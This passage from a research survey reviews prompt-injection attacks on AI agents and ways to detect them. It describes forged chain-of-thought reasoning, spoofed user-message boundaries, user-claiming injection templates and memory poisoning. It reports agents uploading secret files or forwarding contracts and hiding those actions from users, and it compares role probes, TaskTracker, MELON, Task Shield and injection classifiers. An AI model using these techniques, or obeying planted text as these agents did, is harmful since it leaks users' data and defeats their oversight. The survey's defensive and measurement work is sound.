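3. They recorded the model's internal state $h_t$ at each token $t$.
4. They trained a linear classifier to predict the tag from that state.

The words were the same in all five versions, so the probe could learn only how the tags changed the internal state. It outputs a probability for each role. For example, a token's "Userness" is $P(\text{user} \mid h_t)$.

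They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening between a user and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The table shows how strongly the probe registered the model's reasoning as reasoning when they changed only the tags.

| Tags on the conversation | Average probability of the reasoning role |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

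With correct tags, the user's messages scored only 3% on the same measure and the final answers 5%, so the probe could distinguish the roles. But the tags had almost no effect on how the probe classified the reasoning text. Even inside user tags, the probe gave that text only a 2% probability of being user text.

A second test was closer to an actual injection. The researchers put the users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags. In four open models, these messages still registered as user text with an average probability of 76% to 88%, and as tool output with at most 20%.

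However, the probe measures the role only along the directions that tags produce in neutral text, and a model might also encode the true tag in another form that the probe would miss.

### How confusion predicts obedience

Ye and colleagues tested the idea with an attack they call CoT Forgery (CoT stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning). A second language model wrote fake reasoning that imitated the target model's style and justified a harmful request. The six target models, all from OpenAI, complied with 0% to 4% of 313 harmful requests when these were sent plain or with standard attacks. When the forged reasoning was added, o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models complied with more than 80%, and the three GPT-5 models with 17% to 52%.

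The same method worked on agents. The researchers asked an agent to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a secret file. The command alone succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts, except against gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%.

Two variations suggest that the style of the forgery mattered more than its argument. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% and 63% success). But when the researchers rephrased the forgeries without the target's characteristic wording, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Rephrasing also lowered the average probability the probe gave to the forged text being reasoning, from 79% to 29%. The models' real reasoning averaged 68%.

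They also tested ordinary injections, which imitate the user. They wrote 212 templates around one fixed command to send out a file. Some templates said outright that the command came from the user, and others imitated the message headers of chat software. They placed the injections in randomly chosen web pages, ran 1,000 attempts and measured the Userness of the command alone. The success rate was 2% in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. The 24% of templates that claimed to speak for the user accounted for all of the top 5% by Userness. Stating a role in the text therefore moved the internal state in the same direction as a real tag.

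The command was always the same, so a more tempting request cannot explain the rise from 2% to 70%. But the surrounding template varied, and some templates might raise both Userness and obedience for separate reasons. A probe reading of Userness taken before the model acts could therefore predict the action without Userness causing it.

### Whether the role signal controls the action

One way to test whether an internal state causes an action is to change the state and see whether the action changes. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) did this in small open models, mainly Qwen-2.5-7B. The study first compared commands that a user wanted carried out with the same commands inside a note that the user wanted summarised. A probe of the model's internal state distinguished the two with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It still did so when the researchers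 reversed the link between quotation marks and role after training. A classifier that saw only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.51.

They then took pairs of requests that called for different tools, a weather service and a calculator, and transferred one component of the internal state from one request to the other:

$$h' = h + d\,d^{\top}(h^{D} - h)$$

Here $h$ is the state of the edited request, $h^{D}$ is the state of the other request, and $d$ is the direction from the average "data" state to the average "instruction" state. The edit changes the state only along $d$. In layers 8 to 16, it never changed which tool the model chose. In layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases, while transferring everything except the component along $d$ changed it in only 4% to 7%. The role could therefore be read from the model's state several layers before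 an edit along $d$ could affect the model's choice.

The late effect is hard to attribute to role alone. Both requests in each pair were genuine user requests and differed only in the tool they needed, so the transferred component presumably also carried information about the tool.

Yu and colleagues also edited runs from AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks with planted instructions. They swapped entire internal states at layer 20 between runs where the attack had succeeded and runs where the model had resisted it. With a state from a successful attack, the model carried out the attacker's goal in 65.4% of the runs where it had resisted before. The reverse swap lowered the attack success rate to 15.2% in runs where the attack had succeeded. More selective edits made attacks succeed less often when applied at the planted text or just before the action, but had little effect at random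 positions.

These results limit what a developer can learn from a role probe. A probe may predict that an attack will succeed without showing where the model could be corrected. A model could also represent a command correctly as data and still act on it. The two studies also measured different things. Ye and colleagues asked which speaker a text resembles, whereas Yu and colleagues asked whether the user had authorised a command. In Yu and colleagues' main probe test, authorised and unauthorised commands both arrived in a user message. Ye and colleagues tested models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, while those in Yu and colleagues' study had at most 9 billion.

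### Forged boundaries and the order of messages

Style is only one of the clues that models use to identify who is speaking. Ordinary text cannot contain the special tokens that mark where each message begins, so a model could identify every speaker reliably by finding the latest such token and reading the role that follows it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) points out that even a two-layer transformer could do this. But models seldom see forgeries in training, so less reliable methods work just as well there. A model can learn to rely on a message's content or on anything that looks like a message boundary.

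An attacker can exploit the second habit by typing an imitation of the boundary marker, followed by a request in a user's style. The software converts the imitation into ordinary text tokens, but models often respond as if a new user message had begun. Edelman and colleagues use the term "spoofing" for attacks that impersonate the user role.

To separate a model's willingness to do a task from its mistake about who asked for it, they also measured how often each model carried out the attacker's task in AgentDojo's workspace tasks, both when the real user requested it and when the request was forged in a tool output.

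| Model | Real user asked | Forged request | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 refused most of the attacker's tasks, but it refused them about equally often when the user asked. In this test, it was protected by how it judged the task, and recognising the source added nothing. In a second test, the attacker's tasks were as harmless as the user's, so there was nothing suspicious to refuse. The forgeries succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where they succeeded 72.5% of the time. The setup favoured the attacker because it allowed any characters in the tool output, whereas real tools can strip out imitation markers. Models differed in how much they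 relied on content and how much on structure.

An instruction's position also affects whether a model follows it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models harmless, contradictory instructions, such as different ways to capitalise a field name. They kept the wording fixed and varied each instruction's position, message role and label. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. This fell to 23% to 63% when the instructions were in separate messages.

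For some models, order mattered far more than the source. Qwen3-14B without extended reasoning followed the later line in 89% of conflicts between a user's message, a tool result and a saved note, but preferred the user to the tool result in only 53%. The newer and larger Qwen3.5-27B, also without extended reasoning, followed the later line in 62% and preferred the user in 76%. In an agent loop, tool outputs normally come after the user's request, so a preference for later text helps the attacker. The user is also unlikely to hear about the conflict, since by a keyword count, at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned a conflict or hedged.

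### Harmless text that reads like an instruction

If models respond to how a text sounds, they should also obey lines that nobody meant as an attack, such as an old comment in a contract draft to shorten a paragraph, or a note about the output format left in a copied web page. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test called DistractionIF from such leftovers. Each item has one real task, such as translating or editing a text, and the text contains three stray remarks from a pool of more than 40. A model passes only if it does the task, keeps the format and follows none of the remarks.

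Without extended reasoning, larger Qwen3 models did worse than smaller ones. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, passed 66.0% of the items, while the largest, with 235 billion, passed 37.6%. Researchers call this inverse scaling. All-or-nothing scoring magnifies the gap too. If each item had five independent and equally hard criteria, these scores would correspond to pass rates of 92% and 82% per criterion.

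Su and colleagues attribute the decline to over-interpretation by larger models. They think a small model treats the whole text as material to process, while a large one picks out a main body and reads the remarks around it as requests. They also found that the gap in probability between faithful and distracted outputs shrank as the models grew. Extended reasoning lowered the scores of the standard Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters but raised those of three mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token.

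The small model may score high because it fails to recognise a remark as a possible request, which is not an ability anyone would want in an agent. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the test items and the model answers, so they may be more uniform than real leftovers. But acting on these remarks is the same failure as obeying an injection, except that the remarks have no malicious intent. In both cases, the model acts on a line in its material as if the user had asked for it. A detector that looks for malice would miss these remarks, and learning to refuse suspicious requests would not prepare a model to refuse a harmless one.

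### A public competition

The security company Gray Swan held a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes to find out how often people can hijack current agents. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered using office tools, coding and operating graphical interfaces. The published figures exclude a trial round that used four of the scenarios.

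Participants could fill in one piece of text, such as the body of an e-mail or a comment in a code file, and see how the agent responded. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out a specified harmful action. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to show no sign of that action. An automatic check determined whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged the reply.

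The participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts, and at least some worked on every model. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.8% against Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a successful attack in all 37 scenarios against Gemini and in 13 of the 37 against Opus.

These rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because an attack counts as successful only if the agent's reply also conceals the action from the user. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the judge's check for concealment in about 53% of those cases. For Opus, only 23.7% of harmful actions passed. Its overall rate of 0.5% therefore implies that it acted harmfully in about 2% of attempts, and in most of those cases its reply might have given the user a chance to notice.

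General ability predicted robustness poorly. Across the 13 models, those that scored higher on a hard science test fell for slightly fewer attacks, but this could easily be due to chance. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the larger models were more robust, the opposite of what Su and colleagues found in Qwen3. Dziemian and colleagues attribute most of the differences in robustness to how each company trains its models.

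Fake reasoning was the most successful of the 27 strategies identified, which matches the experiments with forged reasoning. Its lead was small, though, with success in 4.3% of attempts compared with 3.2% overall, and most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off. Another strategy, telling the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes in wording.

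Gray Swan later reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. No attack that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. An attacker who succeeds against a robust model can therefore often reuse the same text against others.

These success rates don't measure how often attacks occur or succeed in ordinary use. Participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote their attacks and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers usually have to guess both. Gray Swan had extra filters switched off where it could, and a small number of skilled participants produced many of the successes. But each attack had only one turn to work, so the competition did not test longer manipulations.

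### What repetition does

An attacker can send many e-mails, and an agent may read thousands of outside texts a day. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
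| 8.5% | 59% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

At the competition's best rate, 0.5%, an attacker would thus have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. But the competition's results show that attempts are not independent. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 per scenario. If those attempts had been independent and spread evenly, they would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios. Participants broke 13, so the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios.

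The formula can overstate the danger for a particular target, because some tasks may withstand hundreds of attempts. It can also understate the danger, because an attacker who finds a working text will reuse it. When Gray Swan repeated successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked a second time.

### Rates for newer models

The models in the competition date from 2025. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares more recent open-weight models, including the company's own Beam, on two sets of agent tasks adapted from public benchmarks. In each attacked run, a tool output contains one fixed message, written as if it came from the user, asking the agent to complete the attacker's goal first. The table shows how often the agents completed that goal when their instructions did not warn them about injections.

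| Model | MirrorDojo | MirrorDyn |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 38.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 45.4% |

A zero here means no successful attacks in 949 runs on MirrorDojo or 560 on MirrorDyn. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate on MirrorDojo could be as high as about 0.3%. An agent can also have a low rate because it often fails to complete tasks, including the attacker's. Attacks on Nemotron 3 Ultra succeeded only 1.2% of the time on MirrorDojo and 4.6% on MirrorDyn, but it completed just 22% of the MirrorDyn tasks when nobody attacked it.

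Reflection then added a one-paragraph policy that told the agents to treat tool outputs as data and ignore any instructions in them. Beam's rates fell to 0.3% and 0%, and Inkling's to 1.1% and 4.6%. These are large improvements, but the attack stayed the same, whereas a real attacker could adapt to the policy. In a separate test by Gray Swan, an automated attacker had up to 200 attempts per scenario against Beam. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but in most scenarios at least one did.

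On some tests, injected instructions now succeed less often against Claude. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, and describes that model as the company's most robust so far on an external injection benchmark. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong commentary on the card, quotes a success rate of 2.64% for attacks on the model in a web browser, and 0% with an added safeguard called auto mode.

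Many of the remaining successful attacks exploited an older model. When Fable's safety filters flag a task, the system can pass it to a fallback model, often Claude Opus 4.8. According to the commentary, 21 of the 29 successful browser attacks hit a fallback model, as did every successful attack in the coding tests. Users who choose a robust model may therefore be less protected than they expect when a fallback takes over.

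The commentary describes prompt injection as "approaching solved". That is hard to accept as a general conclusion, because in the role-spoofing tests Claude Opus 5, a recent model from the same company, treated forged user requests like real ones. But those tests did not include Fable 5.1, and they gave the attacker more freedom than many real tools would. Anthropic has since released a newer model, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

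### Why rates from different tests cannot be compared

The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on the attacks used to test it. In the competition, 0.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. When Gray Swan reran only the attacks that had already worked against at least one model, the rates were 2.5% and 45%. The competition rates are lower because they also include every failed attempt.

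| Test | Source of the attacks | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | People who adapt after each failure | Harmful action, usually with nothing suspicious in the reply |
| Rerun of competition attacks | Texts that had already worked once | The same |
| MirrorDojo and MirrorDyn | One fixed message | Attacker's goal completed |
| Automated test of Beam | A trained attacker with up to 200 attempts | Attacker's goal completed in one turn |
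| Role-spoofing tests | Forged user messages with any characters | Attacker's task completed |

Attack success rates also depend on whether they are counted per attempt or per scenario. The rate per attempt measures how often an attack works, while the rate per scenario measures how often a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. Beam did well per attempt but poorly per scenario. The competition counted attempts that participants never submitted for judging as failures, so the published rates are slightly too low if some of those attempts worked.

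Results can also depend on the surrounding software, the attacker and the tasks. Reflection used its own harness for every model, so it warns against comparing its scores with published AgentDojo results. The automated attacker that Gray Swan used on Beam had learned from attacks on Claude models, which could make it less effective against others. With the same harness and message, Muse Glimmer's rate was nearly six times as high on one set of tasks as on the other.

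Model rankings can change with the test. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, but that it fell between two older Claude models on coding and computer-use safety tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, objected that the card had placed weaker results on blocking injections beneath a reassuring headline. The headline and the objection can both be accurate, because a company with several test results can lead with the best one. A comparison of two models is most informative when one team tests both with the same attacks, tools and safeguards.

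### Planted text that stays in memory

Some assistants save notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or the state of a project, and the harness loads these notes into later contexts. If planted text gets into the notes, the attack can outlast the e-mail that carried it. Researchers call this memory poisoning. In the calendar task, it could happen as follows:

1. The assistant reads the marketing e-mail, whose hidden line presents an outside address as one that should receive copies of all contracts.
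2. The assistant saves this as a note in its own words.
3. The user deletes the e-mail.
4. A month later, the user asks the assistant to send a signed contract to the lawyer. The harness loads the note, and the assistant copies in the outside address.

By the last step, the context contains nothing the marketer wrote. The note may omit the source of its information, just as a summary made during compaction can preserve a wrong date without its source. The note may also carry more authority than the original text. In the experiments by Laddha and colleagues, saved notes arrived in a user message with a label. If a harness does the same, text that first entered with a tool tag comes back with a user tag.

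The same experiments suggest that a model would often follow such a note. When a user's instruction and a saved note conflicted in separate messages, 16 of the 26 model configurations followed the later message. But Laddha and colleagues wrote the notes themselves, so their results do not measure how often an agent would save a planted instruction.

The attacker needs to get the note saved only once, and every later session that loads it is another chance for the attack to work. If an assistant obeyed a poisoned note in 5% of the sessions that loaded it, and the sessions were independent, the chance of it obeying at least once in 20 sessions would be 64%.

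Memory poisoning has already worked on a commercial product. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack that used planted text to put spyware instructions into ChatGPT's long-term memory, which Dziemian and colleagues list among attacks on real systems. Fixes developed for other channels may not work as well for memory. Yu and colleagues, who included poisoned memory among the sources they tested, found that internal edits that reduced attacks through one source generally worked less well on another.

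## Detecting irrelevant, false and hostile input

A planted instruction can persist after the e-mail that carried it is gone, so a detector is most useful before the text enters the agent's context. Irrelevant, false and hostile text need different detectors because recognising each requires different information.

In the calendar task, the lunch invitation is irrelevant because the user didn't ask about lunch. If they had, it would be the most important e-mail in the inbox. Whether 14 March is wrong depends on the lawyer's later message. The marketer's hidden instruction to forward the contract is hostile because of its source and content. If the user had typed the same words, forwarding the contract would be part of the job. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) adds that the agent's permissions matter, since the same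 text can be harmless to an isolated chatbot and dangerous to an agent that can write to a database.

### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Most detectors output a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but flags more harmless text. If a share $b$ of documents is hostile, and the detector flags a share $d$ of the hostile documents and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the chance that an alarm is right is

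$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose one document in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 95% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million documents, it catches 95 of the 100 hostile ones but also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of the documents it flags are hostile.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million documents | Share of alarms that are right |
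|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

Data from a deployed browser agent show the same problem. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected about 603,000 web pages that a classifier had flagged while the agent was reading them. They added pages that matched suspicious phrases and removed duplicates, which left about 1.09 million. Three language models then judged each page twice, and 58,036 pages (5.3%) received at least four of the six votes for containing an injection. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, at most about 11% of its alarms would have been right. The share of hostile pages on the web remains unknown, because the collection left out pages that raised no suspicion.

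False alarms also add up within a task. With a 1% false-alarm rate and independent errors, an assistant that reads forty harmless e-mails has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. If every alarm stops the task, the detector does more harm in most inboxes than attackers would. A developer can instead send flagged text to a second detector. With the same error rates and independent errors, 47% of the texts flagged by both detectors would be attacks, and the pair would still catch 90% of attacks. Real detectors often fail on the same texts, so the gain is likely to be smaller.

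### Relevance graders

A relevance grader scores how well a document matches the user's request, and the harness drops documents that score below a threshold. Search systems usually compute the score by comparing numerical representations of the two, but a language model can also read both and judge whether the document helps. In the calendar task, either method should remove most of the thirty-seven unrelated e-mails. A grader could also mark irrelevant passages for the attention masking that Kukreja and colleagues tested.

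Hard negatives are more difficult to detect. The old e-mail names the right contract and gives a deadline, so it may score higher than a brief update from the lawyer. The conventional retriever also made errors on such close competitors in the largest collections that Gollapudi and colleagues tested. A grader that reads documents one at a time can also discard a document that matters only in combination with another, such as an e-mail saying that "Tuesday's change applies to both contracts".

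Attackers can also tailor their text so that the grader rates it relevant. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a public contest in which people tried to make a simulated e-mail assistant send an unauthorised message. In two of the four levels, an attack e-mail first had to rank among the ten most relevant to the user's question, and teams used the subject line to raise its ranking. The marketer could do the same by mentioning the contract.

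### Cross-checks and uncertainty

A cross-check compares a claim with evidence from elsewhere. The result is agreement, conflict or a lack of evidence. For the calendar task, the assistant could list every deadline given for the contract, along with who sent it and when. The list would show both 14 March and 28 March, and the lawyer's message would explain the change. To check a tool result, an agent may repeat a calculation or reread a record, such as the booking in the tests by He and colleagues.

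Comparing sources fails when they share an origin, as the false search results did in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Replies often quote earlier messages, so the wrong date, 14 March, might appear in ten e-mails and the correct one, 28 March, in only one. A majority vote would then choose 14 March. When sources conflict, the agent also can't tell from the conflict alone which is right, and each check requires extra tool calls.

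The model's own uncertainty is a cheaper signal. One measure is perplexity, which is high when the model finds the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of a text hard to predict:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A detector can flag strange strings in the input by their perplexity, which is higher when a language model gives the tokens lower probabilities. For example, if the model gives each token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. *PVDetector* (2026) includes a perplexity detector among the methods it compares. An old e-mail or a polite malicious request reads like ordinary text, so its perplexity may not be high.

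Uncertainty in the agent's output can reveal missing evidence, as it did in many of the failed searches that Xia and colleagues studied. It is a poor signal of false input, because entrainment may lead the assistant to enter 14 March with high confidence.

### Attention patterns and changes of task

Two other methods require access to the model's internals. Just before the model answers, AttentionTracker adds up the attention that selected heads give to the original instruction. It raises an alarm if the total is too low, since a successful injection tends to draw attention away from that instruction. A long harmless document also does this, so it could cause a false alarm.

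*PVDetector* also tests AttentionTracker, and sets the thresholds so that at most one of 100 harmless queries raises an alarm. With a sample this small, a detector with an actual false-alarm rate of 3% would meet that limit about a fifth of the time.

TaskTracker reads the model's internal state. The role probes of Ye and colleagues estimate who seems to be speaking, whereas TaskTracker estimates whether outside text has changed the model's task. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, describe the procedure:

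1. The software gives the model the user's request and asks it to list the requests it is about to carry out.
2. Before the model answers, the software records the internal state at the last token.
3. It does the same with the request and the outside text together.
4. It subtracts the first state from the second, and a linear classifier turns the difference into a probability that the text has introduced a new task.

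The researchers trained the classifier on encyclopaedia paragraphs with ordinary instructions inserted. The training data contained no attacks. They tested it on text that contained jailbreaks, malicious requests and coding tasks. In six language models, the area under the ROC curve exceeded 0.99, so a randomly chosen text with an inserted task scored higher than a randomly chosen clean text more than 99% of the time. That figure does not measure the detection rate at a usable false-alarm rate.

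In a harder test on the contest data, TaskTracker caught between 76.1% and 94.9% of 25,323 submissions that had made the assistant call its e-mail tool, depending on the language model whose states it read. It raised no false alarms on the harmless synthetic e-mails. The organisers had used 300 such e-mails to set up the detectors, and with zero alarms in a sample of that size, the true rate could still be about 1%.

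TaskTracker has two weaknesses that matter for an e-mail assistant. Its signal became much weaker when the prompt strongly stated that the text contained instructions to ignore. It also treats every instruction in outside text as a violation, whether harmful or not, so the lawyer's request to update calendars might trigger it.

### Separate injection classifiers

An injection classifier is usually a small model that reads a tool output and returns the probability that it contains an attack. It is the easiest detector to deploy because developers can add it without changing the agent. Most classifiers are not given the user's request or reliable information about who wrote the output, so they score it largely on its wording and format.

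In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen injection detectors on text that agents actually read. For two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, Liu replayed the correct tool calls without a language model to produce tool outputs known to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls and labelled every output that had changed as injected. The third benchmark, BIPIA, consists of e-mails, tables and code answers with inserted attacks.

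The false alarms and blocked tasks in the table are for harmless AgentDojo outputs, with each detector at its default threshold. A task counts as blocked if any of its outputs raises an alarm. The detection rate for each benchmark uses the threshold that gives 1% false alarms on that benchmark.

| Detector | False alarms | Tasks blocked | Detected, AgentDojo | Detected, τ-bench | Detected, BIPIA |
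|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

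A detector's rank on one benchmark only weakly predicted its rank on another. PIGuard was the best on BIPIA but caught almost no attacks on AgentDojo, where it also gave the message "Password updated" the highest possible attack score. False-alarm rates were more consistent between the two agent benchmarks, so a developer can get some idea of them from a small trial.

Training data explains much of the variation in detection. PIGuard was trained on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts without surrounding tool output. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that were in its training data and 55.8% of those that were not, so familiarity with the wording gave no advantage. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found none of their attacks in the parts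 of its training data available for checking. Its training data did include text in a similar format, with instructions planted in documents and tool outputs.

Almost all the detectors missed most harmless-looking requests to do something unrelated to the user's task. In BIPIA, PIGuard caught 93% of these requests, but the next best detector caught only 39%. Even the strongest detector, Horizon-Labs, still has the base-rate problem. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of τ-bench outputs, so if one output in 10,000 were hostile, at most about 1.4% of its alarms would be correct.

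Large models also misclassify pages. Chen and colleagues asked them to classify web pages containing injections and clean copies of the same pages. Most of the injected pages used injections found on live sites. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages, depending on the format. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4% to 5%, but its scores imply that it caught about 80% of the attacks in HTML, compared with about 97% for GPT-6 Astra. Some models recognised an injection when asked to classify it but still followed it when carrying out the user's task.

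The researchers also trained a small, 0.8-billion-parameter text detector. During training, it had to score each attacked page higher than its clean copy, so it could not succeed by learning which topics or layouts attackers prefer. On HTML pages, it caught about 98% of injections with a false alarm rate of 1.35%. On Markdown versions of the same pages, the false alarm rate rose to 7.4%. The training and test pages came from the same collection, and Liu's results suggest that such a detector would do worse on other kinds of text.

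### Re-running a step with the user's request masked

MELON, which Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, introduced, looks at what the agent does instead of how the text is worded. An agent's next action should normally depend on the user's request. If the agent would take the same action without that request, the action probably comes from an instruction in the tool outputs. At each step, MELON works as follows:

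1. The agent chooses its next tool calls as usual, but the harness does not run them yet.
2. A second copy of the agent receives the same tool outputs, with a neutral instruction to summarise them and follow any instructions they contain in place of the user's request.
3. MELON stores the second copy's tool calls from this and all earlier steps, since an injected task may take effect sooner in one copy than in the other.
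4. It converts each call into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the two copies' calls. If any pair has a similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, it raises an alarm.

In the calendar task, MELON would stop the call if both copies tried to forward the contract. It would not intervene if a hidden line influenced only the masked copy, so a failed attack need not interrupt the user's work.

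On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average success rate of four fixed attacks from 16.1% to 0.2%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack from 80% to 68%, and its second run roughly doubled the cost of model calls. MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 harmless tasks (9.3%). Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms flagged real security risks, because the users had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list. But people often delegate this way. The masked copy might also follow the lawyer's request to update calendars, and its entry for 28 March would then match the correct one.

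MELON compares only tool calls, so it cannot detect attacks that work through the agent's reply, such as a recommendation to buy something expensive. Such attacks made up 73% of the 66 misses that the researchers examined. MELON would also miss the old deadline, because that e-mail contains no instruction for the masked copy to follow.

The paper's subtitle calls the defence "provable". The proof concerns an extended version that averages the verdicts of $n$ different neutral instructions. If harmless actions have an average similarity of $\mu_B$, below the threshold $\theta$, the false-alarm rate is at most

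$$\exp\bigl(-2n(\theta - \mu_B)^2\bigr)$$

With $n = 100$, $\theta = 0.5$ and $\mu_B = 0.3$, the bound is about 0.03%. But the bound assumes the verdicts are independent, and a hundred runs of the same model on the same text probably share many errors. That many runs would also be very expensive.

### Checking actions against the user's task

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense that checks whether an action serves the user's goals, rather than whether the text is malicious. A language model extracts every instruction from the user's messages, the agent's plans and the tool outputs. It then estimates, from 0 to 1, how much each instruction or proposed tool call contributes to each of the user's goals. If the contributions add up to zero, Task Shield blocks the call or attaches a warning to the tool output, and reminds the agent of the user's goals.

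This suits the calendar task better than a rule against all instructions in e-mails. Updating the calendar contributes to the user's goal, so the lawyer's request should pass, while sending the contract to a stranger contributes nothing. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Task Shield reduced the success rate of the strongest fixed attack from 47.7% to 2.1% and raised the share of user tasks completed during attacks from 50.1% to 69.8%.

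The checker can fail in the same way as the agent because Jia and colleagues used the same model for both, and both read the attacker's text. The checker rejects an action only if its total score is zero, so an attacker only needs to make the action look slightly useful. The checker also accepts a false date that serves the user's goal.

Giving a detector the user's request does not by itself make it accurate. In Liu's tests, two general models that were given the request with each tool output caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on the agent benchmarks at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best small classifiers caught more. Giving Sheltron the request, in a way its makers had not documented, raised its false-alarm rate on τ-bench from 4.4% to 69.7%.

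The table shows what each method's design suggests it would do in the calendar task.

| Method | Unrelated e-mails | Old deadline | Hidden line | Lawyer's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance grader | Removes most | Keeps | Removes, unless it mentions the contract | Keeps |
| Cross-check | No effect | Finds the conflict | No effect | Finds the conflict |
| TaskTracker | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm | Possible false alarm |
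| Injection classifier | Few alarms | No alarm | Alarm if it resembles the training data | Possible false alarm |
| MELON | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm if the assistant obeys it | Possible false alarm |
| Task Shield | No alarm | No alarm | Blocks the forwarding | Allows |

Only the cross-check finds the wrong date. An assistant with the best available injection detector could still put the wrong deadline in the calendar.

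### How published defences fared against adaptive attacks

Most of the detection rates so far come from fixed attacks, which were written before the detector or without considering it. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and revises the attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such attacks to test twelve published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

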